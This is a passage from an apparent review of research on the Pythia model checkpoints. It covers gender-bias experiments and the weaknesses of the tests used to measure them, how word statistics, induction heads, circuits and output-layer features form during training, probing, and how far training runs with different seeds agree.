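For the gender experiment, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7%) of training for the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, starting at about step 133,000, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version over the last 63 billion tokens (21%), starting at about step 113,000.

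The replacement only changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, which made nearly all of the text's gendered pronouns feminine instead of balancing them. It left names and other gendered words unchanged, so a sentence about "Mr Smith" would have continued with "she". These models were on their second pass through the data, so they had already trained on much the same documents with the original pronouns.

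The team measured the effect with two tests of gender stereotypes, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, and reported the results as graphs:

- On WinoBias, the edit reduced stereotypical answers at every model size. The 6.9B model went from favoring the stereotypical pronoun to favoring the opposite one.
- On CrowS-Pairs, the edit also reduced the bias score at every size, most clearly in the larger models.
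- On LAMBADA, the last-word test, performance fell only slightly, so the edit did not do much general damage.

The team did not report a control run on unedited text, but drift alone would probably not push four models in the same direction on two tests.

The experiment shows that text from the last 7% of training can change how a model uses gendered pronouns, despite the low learning rate. It doesn't show how long the change would last, because the researchers tested the models only during and immediately after the edited stretch. Continuing training on the original text for another 10,000 steps would show whether the models returned to their earlier pronoun use.

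In the longer run on the 1.4B model, the effect of more edited text can't be cleanly separated from that of larger updates, because the learning rate started at about 20% of the peak, roughly twice the shorter run's starting rate.

### What the bias tests measure

Biderman and colleagues had to adapt both tests, since neither was designed for models that generate text.

WinoBias originally tested whether software could work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The Pythia version uses only sentences that fit gender stereotypes, and asks the model to choose a pronoun for one of the occupations. In the published example, a mover greets a librarian and asks where the books are. The prompt asks whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of prompts where the model gives the stereotypical pronoun the higher probability. A score of 1 means the model always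 follows the stereotype, and 0.5 counts as unbiased.

Nothing in that example reveals the librarian's gender, so the adapted test measures which pronoun the model associates with an occupation rather than how well it understands the sentence. This suits a study of bias, but it makes a score of 0.5 ambiguous. If "her" is the stereotypical answer in half of the prompts, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5, the same as a model with no preference. Replacing "he" with "she" throughout the text could easily have moved the models toward always answering "her", so the lower scores don't prove that the models had lost their stereotypes about occupations.

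A constant preference for "her" would not explain why the 6.9B model reversed the stereotype, at least if the prompts are balanced. The edit made nearly all pronouns feminine for movers and librarians alike, so there is no obvious reason it would lead the model to favor "him" for librarians. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. Scoring stereotypically male and female occupations separately would be a simple way to find out what changed.

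CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark designed for models that fill in missing words, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. Pythia's score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence is more predictable to the model, and 50% means no overall preference. The pronoun edit can affect this score without changing any stereotype. If two sentences differ only in "he" and "she", the edit makes the "she" version more predictable, whether or not it is the stereotypical one. The change in the total score depends partly on how many of the stereotypical sentences contain "she".

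The quality of the sentences is another problem. After critics found faulty items in the original CrowS-Pairs, other researchers revised the English version, which Biderman and colleagues used. The scores still fluctuated considerably during training, and the team leaves open whether the models really changed or the test is unreliable.

Small models may score near 0.5 on WinoBias simply because the question is too hard for them, so a 70M model's low bias on the test should not count as evidence that it is fair. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which trained a different suite of open models, found that a similar pronoun test was too hard for most of its small models, and switched to an easier task in which the models only had to predict the pronoun.

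Results for model size also vary by test. Biderman and colleagues describe larger models as less stereotypical on WinoBias but more biased on CrowS-Pairs. In *Seq vs Seq*, larger models of the same general type as Pythia chose male pronouns less often. These results are too mixed to conclude that gender bias either rises or falls with size.

### When gender bias first appears

By step 113,000, where the earlier of the two edits began, any bias had had most of the training run to form. The ten-seed runs in *PolyPythias* are more informative about its origin. Van der Wal and colleagues tested models from 14M to 410M with three measures:

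- **Gender agreement:** whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence such as "Maria blamed herself" to one with "himself".
- **Male preference:** how often the model finds a male word such as "man" more likely than a female one in simple template sentences.
- **Stereotypes:** the gender part of the revised CrowS-Pairs.

The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. Over the same period, they shifted suddenly toward a strong preference for male words. The CrowS-Pairs score also rose around then, but less sharply. These changes happened within the first 0.7% of training, long before the pronoun experiment began, and recurred across seeds.

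The early preference for male words may mostly reflect word frequency rather than stereotypes about particular occupations. Early in training, models rely heavily on how common each word is, and English text often contains more male words than female ones. The model may have connected gender with particular jobs only later.

The bias scores varied much more between seeds than the general pattern would suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written items, rather than to real differences between the models. Researchers could check this by splitting each test in half and seeing whether the seeds that score as most biased on one half, out of the ten, also do so on the other. If they don't, the variation is probably noise.

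*Fairness Dynamics During Training* by Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) appears to be the most detailed study of gender bias across the checkpoints of a larger Pythia model. They gave the 6.9B model WinoBias sentences about two people, only one of whose genders was clear from the sentence. They then asked for the gender of one of the two, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as options. "Not specified" was the right answer for the person whose gender was unclear.

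A test that counts only the top answer scores a 34% preference the same as a 95% one. Patel and colleagues instead measured how far the model's probabilities were from the ideal of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. They repeated the test with the options in five different orders.

Up to about step 80,000, the 6.9B model did about equally well whether the right answer was "male" or "female". After that, it became better at answering "male" and more confident in that answer, and the difference between the error scores for the two answers grew from 0.05 to 0.73. When the sentence did not specify a person's gender, the 6.9B model was also more likely than the 160M model to assume one, usually male.

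This late divergence is consistent with the early shift in *PolyPythias*. A small model can assign a higher probability to the word "man" after 500 steps, but answering a multiple-choice question about a sentence takes abilities that develop later. When bias appears therefore depends on how researchers test for it. The late divergence also comes from a single training run of the 6.9B model, so a run with another seed might diverge at a different time or not at all.

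Patel and colleagues propose stopping the run at step 80,000, which would reduce the difference between the scores by 92.5% and lower accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. They acknowledge that this would avoid the bias rather than remove its cause, and that other biases might be worse at that checkpoint. Stopping there would also be odd in practice, since the learning rate is still nearly half its peak and most abilities would benefit from further training.

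Their comparison with the original Pythia measure shows how fragile the results are. They report that the 6.9B model's stereotype score fell slightly during training, which they interpret as a slight increase in bias. A lower score means more bias only if the score was already below 0.5, yet Biderman and colleagues found that the same size of model favored stereotypes before their edit. The two teams may have used different prompts or different versions of the model, but a robust measure should at least show the same direction of bias in both studies.

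### Changing the text from the start

To find out which text creates a bias, researchers need to change the text before the bias forms. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, did this with small models that learn to fill in missing words. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the genders reversed, which made the training text about 59% longer. For a control version, they instead added the same number of randomly chosen duplicates.

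The original model acquired bias early in training. The gender-balanced text clearly limited its growth, while the random duplicates reduced bias only slightly. The result held across four seeds. In another experiment, removing toxic sentences also reduced bias, and removing the same number of other sentences had less effect.

Unlike the late pronoun edit, these experiments show that the balance of the text affects how bias forms. Their results may not carry over to Pythia, which predicts the next word and was trained on far more text. Trhlik and colleagues also relied partly on CrowS-Pairs, so their results share some of its weaknesses.

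A similar experiment on Pythia would take little compute if it covered only early training. At EleutherAI's original speed, training the 160M model to step 3,000 takes about 22 GPU-hours. Researchers could train several seeds on the original text and on a gender-balanced version, then compare when the preference for male words appears. If that preference disappeared in the balanced runs but occupational stereotypes still formed later, the two would need separate explanations.

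A developer who knew that the balance matters would still not know what balance to choose. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should depict women in each profession at the rate found in US labor statistics. Matching that rate in the training data isn't enough, because models can amplify the imbalances they learn from, and no current training method reliably produces the desired result. Biderman and colleagues also say that research on gender bias has yet to build on suites such as Pythia. *PolyPythias* and the work of Patel and colleagues are early exceptions, but neither changed the training text.

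## How abilities and internal mechanisms form during training

Tests of gender bias can show when a model's answers changed, but they reveal little about what changed inside the model. Developmental interpretability studies a model's internal mechanisms by examining how they form during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, researchers in this field typically ask whether an ability appears suddenly and which stages come before a given mechanism.

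In much of the earlier work, researchers trained small models for the purpose, often on artificial tasks with a known solution. Pythia lets them ask the same questions about models trained on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. Many changes seem to cluster in the first few thousand training steps, but their timing depends a good deal on how researchers measure them.

### What counts as a stage

Researchers use "stage" and "phase transition" to describe changes in a model's behaviour, its internal structure, or the geometry of its loss, meaning how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The three kinds of change need not happen together.

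The behavioural study *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". The probability of the correct forms barely changed at first, began to rise before 100 million tokens (about step 48), and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens (steps 480 to 4,800). By then the models favoured the correct form by a factor of 30 to 35.

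The same study measured how closely the models' internal representations of the words resembled their final versions. This similarity started rising well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion (about step 48,000). Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because a high learning rate can keep changing a representation long after it carries the word's meaning.

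A claimed training stage is more convincing if it recurs in other models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of a model to the next. In the 410M Pythia model, this abruptness jumped by 67% at step 256, but the jump could be peculiar to that model size or training run. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, interpret the training of the 1.4B model as a phase transition, because the paths that documents take through its layers begin to converge on one region. This convergence distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, but it doesn't link the change to any particular ability.

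### Word statistics

The simplest way to predict text is to ignore the context and rely on how common each token is, known as unigram statistics. Bigram statistics measure how often each token follows the previous one. In "the cat sat on the mat", "the" makes up a third of the words, and the word after "the" is "cat" half the time and "mat" the other half. Trigram and 4-gram statistics use the previous two and three tokens, respectively.

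Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether Pythia models learn these statistics in order:

1. Count how often each token and each pair of tokens appears in the Pile.
2. Generate artificial text from the counts alone. For unigram text, draw each token independently. For bigram text, draw each token according to the one before it.
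3. Measure each checkpoint's loss on this text.

A model that has learned only token frequencies will predict unigram text, which is sampled from those frequencies alone, about as well as possible. Once the model also uses grammar and meaning to make predictions, it should do worse, because unigram text has neither. If the loss on unigram text falls and then rises during training, the model probably relied on token frequencies for a while and then stopped relying on them alone.

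In all the models, from 14M to 12B parameters, loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. Unigram loss reached its low point first. Loss on trigram and 4-gram text never rose, although trigram loss levelled off at around the same time. The models had therefore begun to use more context than word pairs within the first 0.2% of training.

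After step 1,000, loss on the artificial text fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had started to infer its statistics from earlier tokens in each sequence. If so, their predictions should improve toward the end of the sequence. In the 12B model, the team found some improvement on unigram text by step 1,000, but on bigram text only after step 8,000.

In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. The team suspects that these models have too little capacity to keep the simple statistics alongside more sophisticated ones. The small Pythia models' general decline late in training could also explain the rise.

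The early pattern doesn't seem to depend on the learning-rate warm-up. In extra 14M and 70M models trained with a warm-up ten times as long, the overall shape of the curves did not consistently change.

Belrose and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the order. They write a model's expected loss as a sum of terms, each combining one statistic of the data with the model's sensitivity to it:

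expected loss = Σ (sensitivity to the statistic ÷ a factorial) × (value of the statistic)

The factorial grows quickly with the complexity of the statistic, so complex statistics contribute little to the loss at first, and learning the simple ones can reduce it more. The team also proved that, for text, the statistics in this sum correspond to the frequencies of token sequences. The argument that simple statistics are learned first assumes that an untrained network is not unusually sensitive to complex ones, so it makes this order plausible without proving it.

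A low loss on bigram text shows that a model's predictions resemble bigram predictions, but the model may arrive at them in some other way. Belrose and colleagues set out two tests of whether a model relies on simple statistics. A model that does should perform well on data that contains only those statistics, and its predictions should change when researchers alter those statistics in real data.

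They ran both tests on image classifiers. In the second, they edited pictures to match another category's average pixel values and correlations. When this effect peaked, one type of classifier assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to that category, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. They ran only the first test on Pythia. The second would involve changing the word-pair statistics of real sentences and checking whether early checkpoints follow the change.

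*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a study by Chang and Bergen that identified circuits for bigram prediction in Pythia, and a study of OPT that found neurons apparently dedicated to particular short sequences. These findings make it more likely that the models actually compute such statistics.

### Induction heads

Counts from the training text don't help a model predict an invented name. Suppose a story introduces Captain Zorbek, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Zor" and "bek". When "Captain Zor" appears later, the only good reason to predict "bek" is that "bek" followed "Zor" earlier in the story.

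Models can do this with an induction head. Attention heads are the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. In the usual account, two heads work together:

1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer adds a note to "bek" that the previous token was "Zor".
2. At the second "Zor", the induction head searches for a token with the note "Zor" and finds "bek".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "bek" as the next token.

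The same process works for any pair of tokens, so it is far more flexible than a table of counts. It helps less with Belrose and colleagues' bigram text, where the token that followed a common token last time is only weak evidence of what will follow it next. This may be why the 12B model did not adapt to such text until after step 8,000.

### Circuits that keep their method but change their parts

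In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia's circuits for four simple tasks through training. The first is the name task that Dahiya and Blondin also used, in which the model must name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. In the second, the model sees that a war began in 1732 and ended in "17", and should complete the end year with a number above 32. The other two are matching pronouns to names and matching verbs to subjects.

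To find a circuit, they estimated how much the task score would change if a given connection between components carried the signal from an altered sentence, such as one with the names swapped. They then kept just enough of the most important connections for the circuit alone to reach at least 80% of the full model's score. They repeated this at each checkpoint for sizes from 70M to 2.8B. For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only performance, because finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

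In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 950), and the ability to choose a valid year followed immediately. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, either as the models improved on the name task or just before. Larger models did not develop these heads noticeably sooner.

The 6.9B and 12B models learned the name task more slowly than the models from 410M to 2.8B. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast the attention heads can form. But the two largest models also had the lowest learning rates, which could have slowed their learning.

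Individual attention heads often changed function after the circuits had formed. In the 160M model, head (4,6), labeled by its layer and position, began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, around step 14,300. Head (5,9), which helped continue sequences such as "11, 12", stopped doing so near the end of training, just as head (11,0) started. Performance on the tasks remained stable throughout.

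To find out whether the model's method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160M model solves the name task:

- Induction heads detect that one name, John, has appeared twice.
- Inhibition heads use that information to steer the copying heads away from John.
- Copying heads find Mary and raise her name's probability, while suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

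They then measured how much each link mattered at earlier checkpoints. If disrupting the inhibition heads' input to the copying heads lowered the score by 1.4 points, for example, and disrupting all of the copying heads' inputs lowered it by 2.0, the link would account for 70% of the effect. The measured shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed, even as individual heads joined and left it. The circuits in larger models worked in much the same way, though they included a type of head that detects repeated tokens, which the 160M circuit lacked.

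This is good evidence that a model can keep a method while replacing the parts that carry it out. But "the same method" here means only that the same types of head pass information to each other in the same order, which could stay true while many details changed. The links between heads account for 50–70% of the effect, so other routes could have grown or shrunk. The measurements also begin only after every type of head has appeared, so they may miss the early dip in which the 160M model favoured the wrong name.

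Tigges and colleagues caution that all four tasks are easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow several methods. They also don't know how one head comes to replace another. Disabling head (4,6) at a checkpoint before step 14,300 and continuing training would show whether other heads take over sooner.

### Features tracked with a crosscoder

A single head can contribute to many tasks, so some researchers track features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity or weights that ideally corresponds to one identifiable property, such as being a plural verb. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions and rebuilds each piece of data from only a few of them.

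Tracking a feature over time is harder. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of the 160M and 410M models and then matched their features. But autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features, so a feature may seem to appear or vanish only because it was poorly matched.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used one to study the output layer, which they call the readout. This layer holds a list of numbers, or row, for every token. To score a token, the model multiplies its final internal state by the token's row:

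score = h · w

Here h is the internal state and w is the row, so a correct answer can become more probable because h changed, w changed, or both did. The score alone is not enough to determine which.

Their crosscoder rebuilds each row from shared features:

row of token v at checkpoint t ≈ Σ z(v, f) × D(f, t), summed over features f

The strength z(v, f) measures how much token v uses feature f and is the same at every checkpoint. The direction D(f, t) can change between checkpoints, so a feature can grow, rotate or fade while keeping its identity. For example, if the token "are" has a strength of 2 on some feature, and the length of D grows from 0.1 at step 256 to 0.8 at step 2,000, the feature's contribution to the row grows from 0.2 to 1.6. A learned threshold determines whether a contribution is large enough to count.

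He and colleagues applied this to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M, Pythia 1B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B. The dictionaries accounted for 81–92% of the variation in the rows. They then combined six measures of change, such as how much the features grew and how far they rotated, to find when several kinds of change happened at the same time.

In the 160M, 1B and 6.9B Pythia models, the output layer changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. In a test that shifted the six measures in time relative to one another, such a strong overlap rarely occurred by chance (p = 0.005 for 160M and 1B, and 0.04 for 6.9B). The end of the window is imprecise because there are no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

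In OLMo 2, the changes peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, at a similar point, 1–3% of the way through its first training stage. This is consistent with the Pythia result but doesn't confirm it, because an overlap that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.12).

The rows also began to reflect word meanings at about this time. By step 1,000, a simple classifier for the 160M model could identify all 35 categories tested, such as nouns for animals, better than at initialization. This also suggests that meanings can form before the representations settle, which happens after 100 billion tokens.

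#### Dates that depend on the output layer

Several changes that other researchers have dated fall in or near the same window. The table converts tokens to steps at Pythia's batch size.

| Change | Pythia models | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word forms start to gain probability | 70M–12B | before 0.1 billion | before 48 |
| Lowest early loss on unigram and bigram text | 14M–12B | 0.13–0.54 billion | 64–256 |
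| Output layer changes most | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 1.1–3.4 billion | 512–1,600 |
| Induction heads appear | most of 70M–2.8B | soon after 2 billion | soon after 950 |
| Name-copying heads appear | 160M–2.8B | 2–8 billion | 950–3,800 |
| Preference for correct word forms levels off | 70M–12B | 1–10 billion | 480–4,800 |

He and colleagues argue that the point in training when an ability appears may sometimes reflect when the output layer learned to express information, rather than when the model acquired it. At step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the 6.9B model's internal state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance.

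Replacing the output layer with one from another checkpoint gave mixed results. On general text, combining the 1B model's step-256 internal states with the step-1,000 output layer lowered the loss by 1.50. For "is" and "are", no intermediate output layer raised accuracy above chance with the 6.9B model's step-512 states, so the internal states must have needed to change as well. The final output layer raised the 1B model's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but rotating that layer to line up with the original reduced accuracy to 56.6%.

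The strongest evidence that the output layer develops at its own pace comes from an experiment on small models. The team trained 31M-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, varying only the output layer's learning rate. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which a typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and the models expressed available information in their outputs sooner. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06.

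Each condition had only one run. The output layer holds about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so the effect could be weaker in larger models.

The histories of individual features are less reliable than the window. In the main 1B dictionary, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when the team left out checkpoints before step 256. The choice of checkpoints can therefore determine whether a feature appears to have peaked early.

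### The geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, suggests a way to detect stages without choosing a task or component in advance. It studies how many nearby settings of the weights would work almost as well as the current ones. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how fast the volume of those settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss, ε, gets smaller:

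volume(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The constants c and m matter less than λ. A model with only two weights, u and v, shows what λ measures:

| Extra loss | λ | Shrinkage of the area when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| u² + v⁴ | 3/4 | 1,000-fold |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 100-fold |

In the first case, the data fixes both weights. In the last, u can rise as long as v falls by the same amount, so the data fixes only their sum. A model with d weights has λ = d/2 if the data fixes all of them in the ordinary way, and a lower λ if some combinations of weights are free to vary. The coefficient therefore measures a model's effective complexity.

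Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Instead, researchers sample weights near a checkpoint and see how much the loss rises:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the checkpoint)

The sampling favors low loss and closeness to the checkpoint's weights w*:

probability of w ∝ exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of data samples, β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and γ sets how closely it stays to the checkpoint. If nβ is 1,000 and the sampled weights have an average loss 0.05 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 50.

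*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains why training might happen in stages. The theory it uses predicts that, in an idealized form of Bayesian learning, a network can jump between qualitatively different solutions. The paper also derives that a training text's influence on the model should peak at these jumps. If so, which texts seem to have taught a model something would depend on the checkpoint a researcher examines. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so researchers run experiments to test whether networks trained that way behave similarly.

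#### Small models and Pythia

The clearest results so far come from small purpose-built models. According to the summary in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the coefficient marks stages of learning in small transformers, and a version for individual components separates attention heads with different known roles. In Pythia, researchers first had to check whether the estimates were meaningful.

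Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, ran one such check. Most of the team works at Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. They reasoned that if many nearby settings work equally well, rounding the weights should do little harm. Their theory gives the precision required as:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

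For checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 for the models shown.

That is encouraging because the two measurements work in different ways. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, which can often produce a high R² even if neither explains the other. A smooth rise is also not evidence of separate stages. Urdshals and colleagues say the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

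In a more demanding test, Ji and colleagues asked whether loss geometry shows when the parts of a known circuit form. The task was to close nested brackets, so that "( [ ] (" should continue with ")". With four types of bracket, Pythia 1B reaches only about 60% accuracy by the end of training.

By disabling components, the researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward parts as the circuit. They also located the signal that represents which brackets are still open. Removing it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size had little effect.

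Ji and colleagues then measured the loss geometry of every component at all 154 checkpoints. With standard settings, the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to prevent this produced samples that mostly reflected the limit the researchers had imposed. They therefore used only small changes to the weights, which left the predictions almost intact.

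At the final checkpoint, disabling components with higher estimated coefficients tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified a circuit.

When the curvature of the loss around a component changed during training, the component's importance tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But comparing each component's curvature with the median importance of all components gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the relationship reflects a trend shared by the whole model.

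A version of the estimate that counts how many directions the data fixes was more specific to each component. But among the circuit's components, changes in this count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grow stronger along directions the data had already fixed, so the count doesn't reflect their growth.

At one reported setting, the correction beyond ordinary curvature that singular learning theory is supposed to capture was typically about 0.03% of the estimate within the region where predictions stayed intact. The test covered one task in one model, and if the team used the standard 1B files, the faulty checkpoint at step 116,000 would have slightly distorted the results. Still, it is the most direct test so far in Pythia, and it gives little reason to expect that loss geometry alone can show when a circuit forms.

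### Whether a model uses what researchers can read from it

A classifier trained by He and colleagues could identify a subject as singular or plural from the 6.9B model's internal activity long before the model's answers reflected the distinction. Such a classifier, called a probe, uses whichever direction in that activity best separates the two, but the model itself might not use that direction.

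Xun tested this on six Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end and on four families of question. *Lagged Coupling* compares three measurements:

- how well a probe can read the right answer from the model's internal activity
- how well the model's own output separates right answers from wrong ones
- whether pushing the activity along the probe's direction makes the right answer more likely, compared with equally large pushes in random directions

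The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint, with an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size. The output approached that level much later. For the 12B model, the output's AUC was 0.524 at first, close to guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Stronger pushes did not help either.

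The push made the right answer less likely in four of the other five combinations, all four within the first 2,000 steps. It made the right answer more likely in the fifth, the 12B model at step 8,000. Xun makes no claim about that positive result but sees the early negative ones as a pattern. About two of the 48 tests would be expected to pass this threshold by chance, so five is weak evidence of any real effect.

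Xun concludes that models become readable along a direction well before they can be steered along it. For AI safety, this would mean a probe can be useful for monitoring a model without providing any control over it. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2 showed a similar pattern with smaller effects, which counted as only a "weak" replication under rules Xun had fixed in advance.

The early readability may not show that the models had learned anything. The study begins at step 1,000, so it has no untrained baseline, and even random weights preserve a lot of information about the prompt. In Pythia 1B, Ji and colleagues could read the depth of nested brackets fairly accurately at step 0, whereas the distance to the last open bracket became readable only with training. Adding step 0 to Xun's comparison would take very little compute and show how much of the 0.990 comes from training.

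The failed pushes also don't show that the models ignore the information. A probe finds one direction that predicts the answer, but the model may use the same information through another direction or spread it over several layers. Other experiments on Pythia have found information that does affect the output. Removing the open-bracket signal ruined the 1B model's bracket matching. He and colleagues found eight features of the output layer that largely determined whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Removing them cut accuracy on the 1B model's step-1,000 states from 90% to 49%, while accuracy was 93% after removing similar random features.

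Both of those experiments removed information, while Xun added some. A fairer comparison would remove the probe's direction at each checkpoint and test whether the model's answers get worse. If they got worse only late in training, the delay between when the probe can read the information and when the model uses it would be real. If they never got worse, the probe probably found a direction the model doesn't need.

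## Whether one training run is representative

Most of the Pythia results come from a single training run of each model. If the 6.9B model had started from different random weights and trained on the documents in a different order, it might never have developed its late bias toward "male". Researchers can't test such possibilities with the original suite, because it has only one run for each combination of size and dataset.

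In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and the way the initial weights are chosen. An experiment on one model can support a claim about that artifact, but a claim about the procedure requires several training runs, no matter how many questions the one model is tested on.

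### The cost of repeating runs

Biderman and colleagues estimated that training the suite with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and thought training one copy of each model was a better use of their resources. At EleutherAI's recorded speed, 25 copies of the eight-model set would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, so the estimate comes to about $3 per GPU-hour.

Training the 70M, 160M and 410M models nine more times each would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly half as many as a single 12B run, so it made sense to start with the small sizes.

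Two earlier suites included several runs of the same model. In one, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, a model that fills in missing words, and saved 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of them. The original BERT beat all 25 copies on one standard test and did worse than they did on another. Small differences in training may explain some of this, but the results show that a single famous model can be unrepresentative.

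Like Pythia, the Mistral models from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) predict the next word. They consist of five training runs at each of two GPT-2 sizes, with more than 600 checkpoints per run. One of the larger models has a known fault, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* used only four runs of each size.

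PolyPythias extends this approach to more sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), giving ten seeds per size with the original runs. The 45 new runs have 154 checkpoints each, or about 7,000 in total.

### How far different seeds agree

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

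κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and agree on 70. If both models use all four options equally often, they would agree on 25 questions by chance. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On two science tests, the agreement score between models trained with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question's four options are equally popular, these scores correspond to giving the same answer on about 78% and 63% of questions. Two finished models that differ only in their seed would therefore disagree on more than a third of such questions.

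Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement between runs peaks early because the models all begin by choosing the same wrong default answers, not because they share knowledge. They also compared each run's answers with its own final ones. At step 1,000 that agreement was only about 0.5, lower than the agreement between different runs at the same step.

The figures, which compare each new run with the original, are less reliable at 14M and 31M. The original run at those sizes was probably the mislabelled deduplicated model, so some of the disagreement may come from different training text.

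Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models' full next-token probabilities, using five seeds per size:

- Until about step 16, the models' predictions were nearly uniform and their similarity hardly changed.
- Between steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike, as they learned how common each token is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, as they began to use context in different ways.
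- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started.

The loss fell throughout, so the models' predictions kept improving even as they became less alike. The later differences were concentrated in rare tokens and in nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the finished models' predictions differed more than they had before training. Their predictions were much more similar on common tokens and on function words such as "the".

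The broad course of training varied less between runs than the models' individual answers did. At every model size, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000. Around the same point, probes began to recover more linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity, and for most tasks this measure had levelled off by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical learning phase, although they write that most learning happens in the initial phase.

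They report that the probe results followed almost the same course at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 for the amount of readable information. They conclude from this that small models are a good guide to large ones. But any two curves that rise early and then flatten will be highly correlated, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Whether the same units recur

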